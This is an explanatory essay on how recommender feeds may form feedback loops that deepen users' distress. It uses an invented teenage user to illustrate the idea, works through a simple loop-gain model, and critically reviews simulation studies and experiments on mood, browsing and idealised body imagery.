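# Recommender feedback loops that return distressed users to harmful content, and the attempts to measure them

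## How a feed can mistake distress for interest

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, using predictions from past behaviour. TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's Explore page both use one. Researchers and regulators suspect that such a system can make unhappy people unhappier through a feedback loop, in which recommendations change the user's state or behaviour and that change alters later recommendations. They worry mostly about body image, eating disorders, depression and self-harm.

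Ines, an invented sixteen-year-old user, feels ashamed of her stomach after a remark in a changing room. That evening she searches a video app for ways to lose belly fat and finds an exercise video by a woman with a very flat stomach. She watches to the end, then goes back to look at the woman's waist and compare it with her own. She does not enjoy it. The next day, without searching, she finds four similar videos among her usual ones and stops to watch three. A week later, such videos appear every time she opens the app, and she feels worse than she did on the day of the remark. The way feeds work makes this sequence possible, but evidence is needed to establish how often it happens to real people and how much the software contributes.

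### From a pause to the next video

No platform can score every video each time a user opens the app, so the system first gathers candidates, usually a few hundred, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). This step must be fast but need not be precise. X, which has published code for its own feed (2026), takes candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts. In that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Once Ines has watched a few exercise videos to the end, her numbers are closer to those of other exercise and dieting videos, and more of them become candidates.

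The system then predicts what she would do with each candidate. TikTok's listed predictions include the chance that a user will finish a video, skip it, like it, share it, watch it for a certain time or mark it "Not interested". The predictions are based on how similar users responded to similar posts, and users count as similar mainly because they engaged with the same things. Ines now resembles other people who watched weight-loss videos to the end, a group that probably includes both miserable people and personal trainers.

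Next, the system combines the predictions into one score. X gives the formula as a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights that push a post down. People usually choose the weights and can change them. Narayanan reports that Facebook once weighted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like, then cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020. Some companies now let a model learn how to combine the signals. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe such a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*. They acknowledge that no single signal fully captures a user's satisfaction. Among the gains they report is a 1.39% rise in the time people spend in the app. That is a reasonable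 measure for a business, but it would not show whether someone like Ines felt better or worse for the extra minutes.

Platforms build the feed by sorting posts by score, with some corrections. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. TikTok compares consecutive videos and replaces some that are too alike, for example because they use the same sound. Its stated aim is to reduce repetitive themes. This check catches near-duplicates, but it may well miss ten videos of different women displaying flat stomachs, each with a different song, if cooking videos or football clips appear between them.

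Finally, the system learns from the response. The user's recent history is an input to the model, so a new entry can immediately change the next batch of videos, even if the model itself stays the same. More slowly, the company retrains the model on everybody's behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging twenty seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Systems also show users material unlike anything in their records to see whether they respond, and Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on this. A loop could therefore begin without a search, perhaps with one experimental dieting video on a bad evening.

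### What a pause records

An engagement signal is behaviour that the system counts as interest, such as watching time, likes or shares. The system records watching time as a number of seconds. Ines may watch for forty seconds because the comparison hurts, because she is curious how the woman did it, or because she hopes the exercises will work on her. Another girl watches for forty seconds because she likes working out. If both then swipe on, their entries are identical, and a model that predicts watching time has no basis for treating them differently. Its prediction that the viewer would stay was correct in both cases.

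In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026), a British teenager said that when using Instagram in a low mood, "you happen to hesitate a couple of times on some videos" that match the feeling, and then it spirals. Other participants believed that the app had interpreted their concern, disagreement or attempts to support somebody as a wish to see more. Interviews show how users understand their feeds, but cannot confirm how the software responded to a given pause. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) hypothesises that a recommender system may treat a passing expression of distress as a lasting interest, and may group searches for help and expressions of despair under one topic.

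Users can also give explicit feedback, meaning signals they send deliberately, such as pressing "not interested" or answering Meta's surveys about whether a post was "worth your time". Explicit feedback carries more information about what a person wants, but there is very little of it. Narayanan quotes YouTube engineers who in 2016 trained their model on completed views rather than on thumbs and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more completed views. Ines also has little reason to press "not interested", because she is interested. She wants a flatter stomach and thinks the next video may show her how to get one. To benefit from the button, she would have to recognise that the videos were making her unhappy, and care more about that than about flattening her stomach.

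Designers can choose how much a pause counts. The ranking formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 appeared to leave out dwell, the time a user pauses on a post while scrolling. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan welcomed the omission, arguing that ranking by such involuntary acts promotes material people cannot help staring at. He also approved of the heavy weight on negative feedback. X's code of May 2026 does predict dwell, along with "not interested" responses, though how much either prediction matters depends on its weight.

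Companies may be able to detect distress indirectly, because people who feel bad after using an app may open it less. They check for this with A/B tests, in which they give a change to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group's behaviour with everybody else's. Narayanan thinks companies are good at catching recommendations that hold people for an evening and leave them feeling bad afterwards, because fewer of those users return. Slower effects are harder to catch, since most tests are short. In one long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year. But this method works only if unhappy users leave. If distress brings Ines back to the app more often, her return will be counted as a success.

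### Three links

The suspected loop has three links. In the behaviour link, distress changes what a person searches for, watches or lingers on. In the recommendation link, that behaviour changes what the system shows them. In the exposure link, what they see changes their distress. Ines searched because she was ashamed, the system showed her more flat stomachs because she watched, and seeing them deepened her shame.

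The loop reinforces itself only if a user's distress makes her spend more time watching dieting videos, the app responds to that time by showing her more of them, and they make her feel worse. If the videos fill her feed but don't change her mood, the feed is monotonous and reflects her unhappiness without adding to it. If the app ignores watching time and shows only new posts from accounts she follows, she can still search for dieting videos every night and feel worse each time, but the ranking software doesn't contribute. And if shame made her put the phone away, she would stop producing the watching time that the loop depends on.

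Exposure to recommended content can also reduce distress. Some of the teenagers Winstone and colleagues interviewed found comforting content that strengthened their sense of belonging, and a girl who searches for help with her body image may get a video that helps. Even if every link in the loop is harmful, distress need not keep growing, because each round may add less than the one before until it levels off. Working out how strong the links must be for distress to keep growing requires a formal model.

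### Ordinary videos, many times over

Deleting harmful videos would not solve this problem on its own. Platforms already remove many of them, and TikTok recommends only videos that have passed moderation. But a video of a woman exercising would pass, and probably should, because it breaks no rules and is useful to people who want to exercise.

YouTube acknowledged the problem in November 2023, when it began limiting repeated recommendations of certain videos to teenagers in the United States. A committee of outside experts had helped it identify categories of video that may be harmless when seen once but a problem for some teenagers when seen repeatedly. These were videos that compare physical features and idealise some types over others, idealise particular fitness levels or weights, or show intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique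 needs of teens and pre-teens* now lists six categories, including bad financial advice. YouTube says it set the limits because teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they see repeated messages about ideal standards. That reason is based on expert judgement rather than a measurement of how the repeated videos affected YouTube's users.

Researchers call the categories that concern bodies "idealised content", meaning posts that present thin, muscular or otherwise exceptional bodies or lives as a standard. A moderator who looks at one video at a time cannot see a harm that arises only across fifty of them. The ranking system assembles that sequence separately for each user. The European Commission also objects to repetition in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026).

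### Selection, amplification and reverse causation

Suppose that after a month Ines's feed holds many more dieting videos than that of a classmate who is content with her body. Part of the gap would exist even if the app only showed each girl what she asked for, because only Ines asked for dieting videos. This part is called selection, and it arises because distressed people choose different content. Amplification is exposure beyond what the user's own choices would have produced under a stated alternative, such as a feed without personalisation.

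How much the app has amplified dieting videos for Ines depends on the stated alternative. Compared with a feed of whatever is most popular that week, it has probably multiplied her exposure to them. Compared with an app that has a search box and no feed, it may have added little, if she would have searched every night anyway. There is no natural baseline. Narayanan writes in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* that recommendation algorithms inevitably amplify some speech and suppress other speech, and he points out elsewhere that newest-first is also an algorithm with its own biases.

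Narayanan also rejects asking whether the algorithm or the user is to blame for rabbit holes, since he thinks they emerge from the two acting on each other. That seems right about Ines. The ranking was responding to her lingering, which would have ended with the video if the ranking had not responded. The two contributions therefore shouldn't be expected to add up to a hundred per cent. For anyone deciding whether to change the design, the useful question is what she would have seen under a different one, and that can still be asked.

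Reverse causation can also mislead studies of the exposure link. A survey may find that teenagers who see more dieting videos feel worse about their bodies, when the bad feeling came first and led to the videos. The suspected loop includes this backward path, which is the behaviour link followed by the recommendation link. Those two links alone could produce a correlation between feeds and distress, even if the videos did no harm. Measuring mood before and after exposure helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out an outside cause, such as a break-up, that lowers mood and changes viewing in the same week.

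### What would count as evidence

Researchers would need to show that a change in mood changes what people look for or linger on. They could follow the same people through good and bad days. A more convincing test would alter the mood of a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare what the two halves then do.

Researchers can test the recommendation link without measuring anyone's feelings. They can set up simulated accounts that follow a script, and have some linger on dieting videos while otherwise identical accounts scroll past. If the feeds diverge, the lingering caused the difference. This method is less realistic, because a script lingers more consistently than Ines does. Data donation, in which real users obtain their activity records from a platform and pass them on, is more lifelike but reintroduces selection effects.

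Evidence for the exposure link has to come from people, and the cleanest study would randomly vary how much of the material they see, then measure their distress. Nobody should show distressed teenagers extra dieting videos as a test, but reducing the supply is easier to defend. The results can then be compared with those of a holdout group, randomly chosen users who don't get the change. Only the company can readily do this on a live platform.

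Three good studies, one for each link, would still not demonstrate a loop. The people who linger when they are sad may not be the people the videos harm, and an average effect in each study could hide that hardly anyone has all three links at once. A test of the whole loop would follow the same users for weeks, recording their distress, viewing and recommendations. It would cut one link for a random half of them, for instance by having the system ignore watching time on videos about bodies. If the loop is real, those users should see fewer such videos and then feel better than the rest. Because they feel better, they should then linger less when such a video does appear, which a one-way effect would not produce.

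## Mathematical models of the loop

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how strong the links in the loop must be for distress to keep growing. The published models follow.

### A worked illustration

Let d be Ines's distress on a scale from 0 to 100, and let x be the percentage of her feed that consists of dieting videos. Each depends on the other's value one step earlier:

d(t+1) = d0 + b·x(t)

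x(t+1) = x0 + k·d(t)

Here d0 is the distress she would feel if she saw no dieting videos, and x0 is the percentage of dieting videos she would see in her feed if she felt no distress. The strength of the exposure link, b, is how much distress each percentage point of dieting videos adds. The number k combines the behaviour and recommendation links, and is how many percentage points of dieting videos each point of distress adds to the feed.

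If both quantities settle, d = d0 + b·x and x = x0 + k·d. Putting the second equation into the first gives d = d0 + b·x0 + bk·d, and therefore:

resting distress = (d0 + b·x0) / (1 − bk)

Engineers call the product bk the loop gain, which is the fraction of any extra distress that comes back after one trip round the loop. Suppose d0 and x0 are both 2, b is 0.5 and k is 1, so the gain is 0.5. Ines's distress then settles at 6, and dieting videos make up 8% of her feed. The remark in the changing room adds a lasting 5 points to d0. The app responds with 5 more percentage points of dieting videos, which add 2.5 points of distress, which lead to another 1.25, and so on. The additions shrink and total 10 points, including the first 5, so the loop doubles the remark's effect on her distress.

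With b at 0.9, the gain is 0.9, and the same remark eventually adds 50 points, ten times the initial 5. At a gain of exactly 1, every trip around the loop adds another 5 points. Above 1, every trip adds more than the last, and distress grows until it reaches a limit. There must be a limit because dieting videos cannot fill more than 100% of the feed and Ines can watch for only so many hours a day.

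A stronger loop also takes longer to approach its full effect. The effect passes 90% of its final size after three trips around the loop at a gain of 0.5, but only after 21 trips at a gain of 0.9. If the gain is 0.9 and each trip takes a day, a study that followed Ines for a week after the remark would measure only slightly more than half of the eventual effect.

Using the average gain can also understate the loop's average effect. Suppose half of all teenagers have a gain of 0 and the other half have 0.9. The loop leaves a push unchanged for the first half and multiplies it tenfold for the second, so the average multiplier is 5.5. Calculating it from the average gain of 0.45 would give only 1.8. For the same reason, a modest design change could matter a great deal to a few people. Lowering the gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final effect of a push, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 removes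 only a sixth. One way to lower k is to space out similar videos, which TikTok calls dispersion. If the videos comfort her, b is negative and the loop shrinks the push.

The real relationships are unlikely to be linear, since the tenth image of a flat stomach in an evening may distress a user more or less than the first. Experiments on browsing and mood can help estimate b. Most published models omit b because they represent users' interests or opinions rather than their distress.

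### Interest that grows with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if she likes it and negative if she does not. Each time the system shows her the item, her interest changes by an amount that may depend on its current level and on chance. The paper calls interest degenerate if it moves away from its starting point beyond any limit. Weakly degenerate interest may drift back in between, while strongly degenerate interest never returns.

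The conditions for this are mild. Interest is weakly degenerate if it always has some chance of rising further when above a certain level and some chance of falling further when below it. It is strongly degenerate if, in addition, the size of each step is limited and, once interest is far enough from that level, the average step moves it further away by more than some fixed amount.

In the simplest version, each showing of an item multiplies the user's interest by a constant and then adds another constant. Interest settles if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The multiplier has the same role as the loop gain in the illustration, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the system keeps showing the item forever, so the growth comes from the user's own reactions. The recommender affects only how often she sees the item, and therefore how fast her interest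 grows.

A simulation compared five recommender systems, each of which chose five items from a pool of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the simulated user's interest slightly in one direction, and a refusal moved it back by the same amount. Interest degenerated under every system. It degenerated fastest when the system knew which interests would move quickest, followed by when it knew the user's current interests exactly. Two standard learning methods, which had to learn the user's interests from clicks, were slower, and random recommendation was by far the slowest. A more accurate model speeds up the process because it keeps serving what the user already likes.

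The effect of exploration, which means deliberately showing items the system is unsure about, depended on the amount. A little random noise in an otherwise perfect system made interest degenerate faster, because chance turned up items that the user could become keen on even more quickly. More noise slowed the degeneration. The most effective remedy was to add new items steadily and keep exploring. One of the learning methods stopped degenerating when the pool of items grew slowly, while the other needed faster growth. The two systems with perfect knowledge degenerated however fast the pool grew.

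That remedy may do little for Ines. Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category, and if the category is flat stomachs, a thousand new exercise videos on that theme add no new items to the pool. Their users are all simulated. They acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, so testing the theory on people would require a good substitute measure.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated. Their model compares lists of numbers for users and items, much as X's similarity search does. The more closely an item's list matches the user's, the higher its score and the predicted chance that the user will like it. The system picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. After each response, it adjusts the user's list to improve its predictions,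 so a response to one exercise video also changes the estimates for similar ones.

The model's main assumption is that users like high-scoring items slightly more than the system predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. If the system predicts a 70% chance that Ines will like a video, the true chance is a little higher. When the system raises its estimate, the true chance moves a little above the new estimate, so the system raises it again. This drift becomes weaker at extreme scores, where people's opinions are already firm, but it never reverses.

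From this, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences. Any initial leaning, however slight, moves the system away from that point, and the user's list of numbers grows in magnitude at every step, which they call preference amplification. The proof shows how little drift is needed, but it assumes that people drift, so it cannot show that they do. If Ines's tastes were fixed, the predictions would eventually match them and the corrections would stop.

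Their simulations are also relevant to removing bad content. They created 100,000 artificial items, marked a small share as problematic and started with users inclined to like the problematic ones. Even when only one item in a thousand was problematic, the chance that the system would recommend such items kept rising. Acceptable items that resembled the problematic ones acted as a "bridge" to them. Making the system learn more slowly from each response weakened the effect.

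### A trial on Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment with real users of one of Facebook's video recommender systems. They selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook allows, had made up an average of more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the ordinary ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

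The trial shows that a platform can reduce a repeated kind of video without losing engagement. It did not test the drift, since nobody measured whether these users' tastes had changed before the trial or changed back during it. It also did not measure well-being. In a summary for Meta, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) call the outcome a positive effect on the user experience, which overstates what an increase in likes and comments shows.

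The increase may have another explanation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform changed what it showed users to improve their digital well-being. The results were consistent with the system's learning having reversed the intended effect. A recommender system can keep making similar recommendations because routine feedback provides too little information to change its estimates. Forcing it to show something else produces new information, which may help it match videos to users better and keep them watching longer. If that happened on Facebook, the extra interactions would reflect better matching and might have little to do with relief from unwanted videos.

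### Tastes that pull back

Kalimeris and colleagues include nothing that draws users back towards their earlier tastes. Adding such a pull can change the outcome completely. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent an opinion as a number between −1 and 1. In their numerical experiments, a user who clicks on a recommendation changes her opinion as follows:

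new opinion = 0.25 × original opinion + 0.2 × current opinion + 0.55 × recommended opinion

A user who starts with an opinion of −1 and keeps clicking on recommendations at +1 settles at 0.375. Her opinion has changed sign, but the influence of her original opinion keeps it from moving further. When she stops clicking, her opinion returns towards −1, covering more than half of the remaining distance at each step.

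Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use this model to ask whether users can protect themselves. One simulated user halves her clicking in every block of eight recommendations. Her opinion returns to −1, but by then she has stopped using the platform. Another reduces her clicking only if, at the end of a block, she has drifted more than 0.1 from where she started. She stays close to her original opinion and still gets some enjoyment from the platform. She did best in the experiment, which gave equal weight to enjoyment and avoiding drift.

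In surveys, people report adjusting their behaviour to influence recommendations, which lends some support to the idea of a reactive user. The particular strategies are assumptions that nobody tested on people. They require a user who notices the change in herself, dislikes it and clicks less as a result, whereas in the suspected loop distress makes Ines watch more. The proofs also assume that the platform repeats one recommendation forever. In some of the numerical experiments the platform tries something new every 18 steps, but Mollabagher and Naghizadeh did not model a platform that adapts to changing opinions, which they leave for later work.

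A pull towards earlier opinions may not be enough to keep opinions stable once the platform adapts. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model users who influence one another but remain attached to their inner beliefs. Without a recommender system, their opinions settle. They then add a recommender that is rewarded when its recommendations agree with users' opinions, as a stand-in for engagement, and penalised for polarisation and for moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold. The resulting optimisation problem has a stable solution if the penalties are strong enough, but if they are weak, the highest-scoring recommendations can push opinions outwards without limit. This result is also purely theoretical, and none of these models shows how strongly or how quickly people return to their former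 tastes.

### Harm outside the feed

A recommender system could contribute to harm without ever showing anything harmful. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, assume that the platform filters perfectly. At each step the user either picks one of the recommended items or ignores them and chooses from everything available, on the platform or off it, including harmful material. Ines might turn from her feed to a forum that encourages starvation. The system's objective is:

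chance of a click − λ × chance of harm

The number λ sets how heavily harm counts. Chee and colleagues prove that if users' tastes never change, the best policy for any λ is to recommend the items a user is most likely to click, because the system can prevent harm only by keeping her from looking elsewhere. In that case, a company could add a penalty for harm to its objective and get the same feed as before.

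This changes once tastes move towards whatever people consume. In the main experiments, choosing a harmless item has this effect:

new taste = 0.15 × inherent taste + 0.5 × chosen item + 0.35 × current taste

Recommending a harmless item can now do harm if it resembles harmful ones. The exercise video keeps Ines in the app today, but it may shift her tastes towards the forum's content, making her more likely to go there next week.

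An obvious way to allow for this is to find the best recommendations for her current tastes, calculate where her tastes would then settle, and repeat. Chee and colleagues prove that this approach can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because each round of recommendations still ignores λ. Their method instead calculates how a small change in the recommendations would affect where her tastes settle, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

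They tested the methods on films in five genres, with 100 films and 100 user profiles in each. The starting tastes came from real ratings in MovieLens, a public dataset. A film counted as harmful if the film site IMDb rated it "severe" for violence, drugs or any of three other parental concerns. For action films, the new method reduced the chance of a harmful choice to 5.5%, compared with 7.1% for a system that treated tastes as fixed and 16.2% for random recommendations. It also drew more clicks than either. The paper's largest improvement, 77%, is in the combined objective for science fiction and is measured against random recommendations, a weak baseline.

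Only the starting tastes came from real people. The researchers simulated every later change, and no one checked whether watching a film moves real viewers towards similar ones. The advantage also narrowed when harmful films were made to influence tastes more strongly relative to harmless ones, so it may be smaller in practice if harmful material is particularly absorbing.

### Watching more and gaining less

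The models so far treat a click as a sign that the user wanted the item. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a well-meaning host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next. The thoughtful self gets a say only when the impulsive one is not hooked. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues count its interests as the user's real ones. Let v be the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, W the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q the chance after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more, and p the chance that an item hooks the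 impulsive self. Then, for a user who opens the app:

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wants, and the second covers the part in which she cannot stop. Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, again as invented figures:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
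|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

As a platform raises p, sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing the platform can change, the longest sessions leave the user with no net benefit. If the platform lengthens sessions by raising v and q instead, she is better off. The platform cannot tell which is happening from session length alone, even if it wants to make her happy. Some pull on the impulsive self can also benefit her when the more gripping items are more valuable.

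Decades of behavioural economics support the premise that people choose things they do not want, but Kleinberg and colleagues did not test their formulas on platform users. They also assume that the platform does not adapt its content to the user and that one item does not affect the next, so their model contains no feedback loop. Its only safeguard is the thoughtful self's decision to stay away, which does not protect Ines if distress brings her back to the app.

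### Re-ranking in a crisis

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, come closest to putting distress into the ranking itself. Their method, RankAid, takes the scores from an ordinary recommender system and adjusts them for a user who may be suicidal:

new score = predicted relevance − 0.2 × vulnerability × risk + 0.2 × vulnerability × rescue value

All the quantities on the right run from 0 to 1, and a result below zero counts as zero. Administrators can change the two weights of 0.2 separately. If vulnerability is zero, the ranking doesn't change. At full vulnerability, the score of the thriller *Copycat*, with a risk of 0.7 and a rescue value of 0.3, falls by 0.08. The score of *Toy Story*, with a risk of 0.05 and a rescue value of 0.85, rises by 0.16. *Toy Story* would therefore overtake *Copycat* even if its original score were 0.2 lower.

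Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested this on MovieLens data. A language model, instructed to act as a clinical psychologist, rated almost 3,900 films from their titles, genres and synopses, and labelled 18% of them harmful. The researchers then manually raised the simulated users' vulnerability from 0 to 1. Harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations at a vulnerability of 0 and none by 0.56. The share of films with rescue value rose from 53% to 97%. A standard measure of how well the ranking matched users' own ratings fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider this loss acceptable, and for someone in danger it surely would be.

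The experiment shows that the formula reorders a list as intended. No one in a crisis took part, and the simulated users' vulnerability did not change in response to the films, so the simulation omits the effect of exposure on vulnerability. It is still an assumption that *Toy Story* would calm a suicidal viewer, or that showing fewer harmful films would help. RankAid also needs other software to supply the vulnerability score. If that software wrongly classified Ines's forty seconds as enthusiasm, her score would stay near zero and the formula would leave her feed unchanged.

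## Mood and web browsing: the human half of the loop

The models above rely on assumptions about how people respond to what they see. Kelly and Sharot (2024) tried to measure those responses in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*. Across studies with 1,145 adults, they found that people in a worse mood read more negative web pages, and that reading such pages worsened mood. They call this a self-reinforcing loop. But participants chose what to read, and the analysis left out anything on social media that required a password. The research therefore provides evidence about the behaviour and exposure links, but not the recommendation link.

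### Counting negative words

In study 1, 287 adults from Britain and the United States browsed in Firefox for 20 minutes a day over five days, outside working hours, and then submitted their browsing histories. In study 2, 447 people browsed for 30 minutes on a single day. Kelly and Sharot opened the same pages, copied the text and compared it with a dictionary of words that people had rated from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A page's negative score was the share of its words rated 0.25 or less. The dictionary has 3,081 such words, including "despise" and "danger", and they made up about 3% of what people read.

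The method ignores context, so "danger" counts the same in a thriller and in advice on staying safe. Even so, its scores agreed fairly well with the judgements of 100 people who rated a sample of the pages, and more closely than a language model's scores did. The method also ignores pictures and videos, which is a bigger gap. The video that hurt Ines would get no score, and a cheerful description underneath it might make the page count as positive.

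Participants also completed questionnaires about symptoms, including those of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Many rated their mood just before and just after browsing, on a slider from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

### Small correlations in both directions

People with worse symptoms tended to read slightly more negative pages. This correlation was too weak to identify a depressed person from the negativity of their browsing. It was 0.13 in study 1 and 0.14 in study 2, so the negativity of what people read accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their symptoms.

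The mood ratings, from 164 people in study 1 and 400 in study 2, showed similarly small associations. In study 2, people whose mood was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) lower before browsing read pages that were 0.097 standard deviations more negative. People who read pages that were one standard deviation more negative had a mood 0.093 standard deviations lower afterwards, allowing for their mood beforehand. Study 1 showed the same pattern with smaller coefficients. The association between earlier mood and later reading was only just statistically significant in both studies. Positive words were not consistently related to mood or symptoms.

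These results fit a loop, but an outside cause, such as worry about a parent's illness, could also produce them. Even if both associations are entirely causal, they are weak. Multiplying the two coefficients from study 2 gives a loop gain of about 0.01, so after a drop in mood, one browsing session would cause a further drop only 1% as large. Errors in measuring mood and reading probably make the associations look weaker than they are, and some people's will be much stronger than average. Still, these figures give little reason to expect that most people would spiral if left to browse on their own. A feed could raise the gain considerably if it responded to a slight change in what someone views with a large change in what it shows them.

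### Changing what people read

Study 3 was an experiment with 102 adults. Each read two pages, drawn either from six very negative ones or from six neutral ones that earlier participants had visited. Those who read the negative pages were in a worse mood afterwards. Which pages they had read accounted for about 15% of the variation in mood that their earlier mood, age and gender did not explain. (The paper appears to print the two groups' average moods the wrong way round, since its text and regression both show the negative group feeling worse.)

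Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Negative words made up 3.4% of the text on the pages the negative group chose, compared with 2.6% for the neutral group, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

The first result is good evidence that reading negative content can lower mood for at least a few minutes. The second is weaker evidence that low mood leads people to read such content, because Kelly and Sharot changed mood only by changing what people read. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity, whatever their mood. Lowering mood in some unrelated way, perhaps with sad music, would have avoided this problem.

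The experiment also lacked random assignment. Kelly and Sharot recruited the two groups through identical advertisements within 35 minutes of each other, which makes large initial differences unlikely but doesn't exclude them. They then dropped 37 of the 139 participants because their browsing had yielded too little text. This browsing came after the assigned pages, so the pages could have affected who was dropped. If the negative pages led some people to watch videos instead of reading, for example, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

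The scores from the earlier studies make the second result look less like a spiral. Participants in those studies averaged about 3.1% negative words when browsing as they pleased. The negative group's 3.4% was only slightly higher, although the group had just read extremely negative pages, and the neutral group's 2.6% was further below the average. The comparison is rough because different people browsed for different lengths of time. But it suggests that people who had read something very negative soon returned to more or less ordinary browsing.

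Sharot told MIT News that after people with existing symptoms browse negative content, "their symptoms become worse". That goes further than the paper, which says only that changes in mood could eventually affect symptoms. The experiment measured mood over minutes, and none of the studies followed symptoms over time.

### Warning people about a page

Kelly and Sharot also tested whether people would avoid negative pages if they knew what to expect. In study 4a, 109 adults saw three sets of Google results. Each set contained one positive, one neutral and one negative page on the same topic, and participants chose one page to read for 90 seconds. About half saw a scale beside each result, running from "feel worse" to "feel better", with an arrow showing where the page fell.

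People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages, though the difference was small and only just statistically significant. They also chose more positive pages, but that difference narrowly missed significance. Again, Kelly and Sharot did not randomly assign people to the groups.

In study 4b, all 200 participants saw the labels. They picked positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24% of the time, and reported better moods after the more positive pages. Kelly and Sharot conclude that labels can help people make choices that improve their mood. That may be true, but the study had no unlabelled group, so they could not compare moods with and without labels. Their analysis also controlled for mood at the start of the session but not before each choice, so people who had already cheered up may have been more inclined to choose cheerful pages.

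Labels would have drawbacks in any case. Kelly and Sharot point out that a smoker may need to read unpleasant facts about cancer, and they recommend showing scores for usefulness and knowledge alongside the emotional one. They also have an interest in the idea, since a patent is pending on their labelling method, according to the Affective Brain Lab's *Digital Diet* page. A "feel worse" label might make Ines hesitate before opening a search result, but she might well open it anyway if it promised a flatter stomach. In a feed that plays the next video automatically, she would have no list of results to choose from.

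### A hundred seconds of idealised bodies

Evidence on the images and videos that Kelly and Sharot left out comes mainly from short experiments. *Does medium matter?* (Gurtala and Fardouly, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 211 female psychology students, aged 17 to 28, to four groups. Two groups saw ten attractive, thin and toned women from social media, either in photographs or in short videos. The other two saw photographs of living rooms or video tours of houses. Each item lasted ten seconds, so exposure took less than two minutes in total. The researchers removed sound, captions and likes.

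Before and after, the students rated their negative mood and their satisfaction with their appearance from 0 to 100. They also completed ten sentences beginning "I am", and the researchers counted how many concerned physical appearance. This count measures self-objectification, the habit of viewing one's own body as an outside observer would.

| What the group saw | Appearance satisfaction | Negative mood | Sentences about appearance |
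|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of women | 48.2 → 44.6 | 41.7 → 43.4 | 0.45 → 0.93 |
| Videos of women | 53.5 → 46.6 | 37.6 → 41.0 | 0.33 → 0.76 |
| Photographs of rooms | 51.1 → 51.8 | 41.7 → 39.4 | 0.47 → 0.35 |
| Videos of houses | 55.3 → 54.3 | 36.1 → 35.2 | 0.50 → 0.54 |

All three measures worsened among the students who saw the women and showed no significant change among the others. Satisfaction fell further after videos than after photographs, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than study 3. It is still uncertain whether the women's idealised looks caused the decline, because the comparison groups saw no people at all. Ordinary-looking women in bikinis might also have prompted the students to think about their own bodies.

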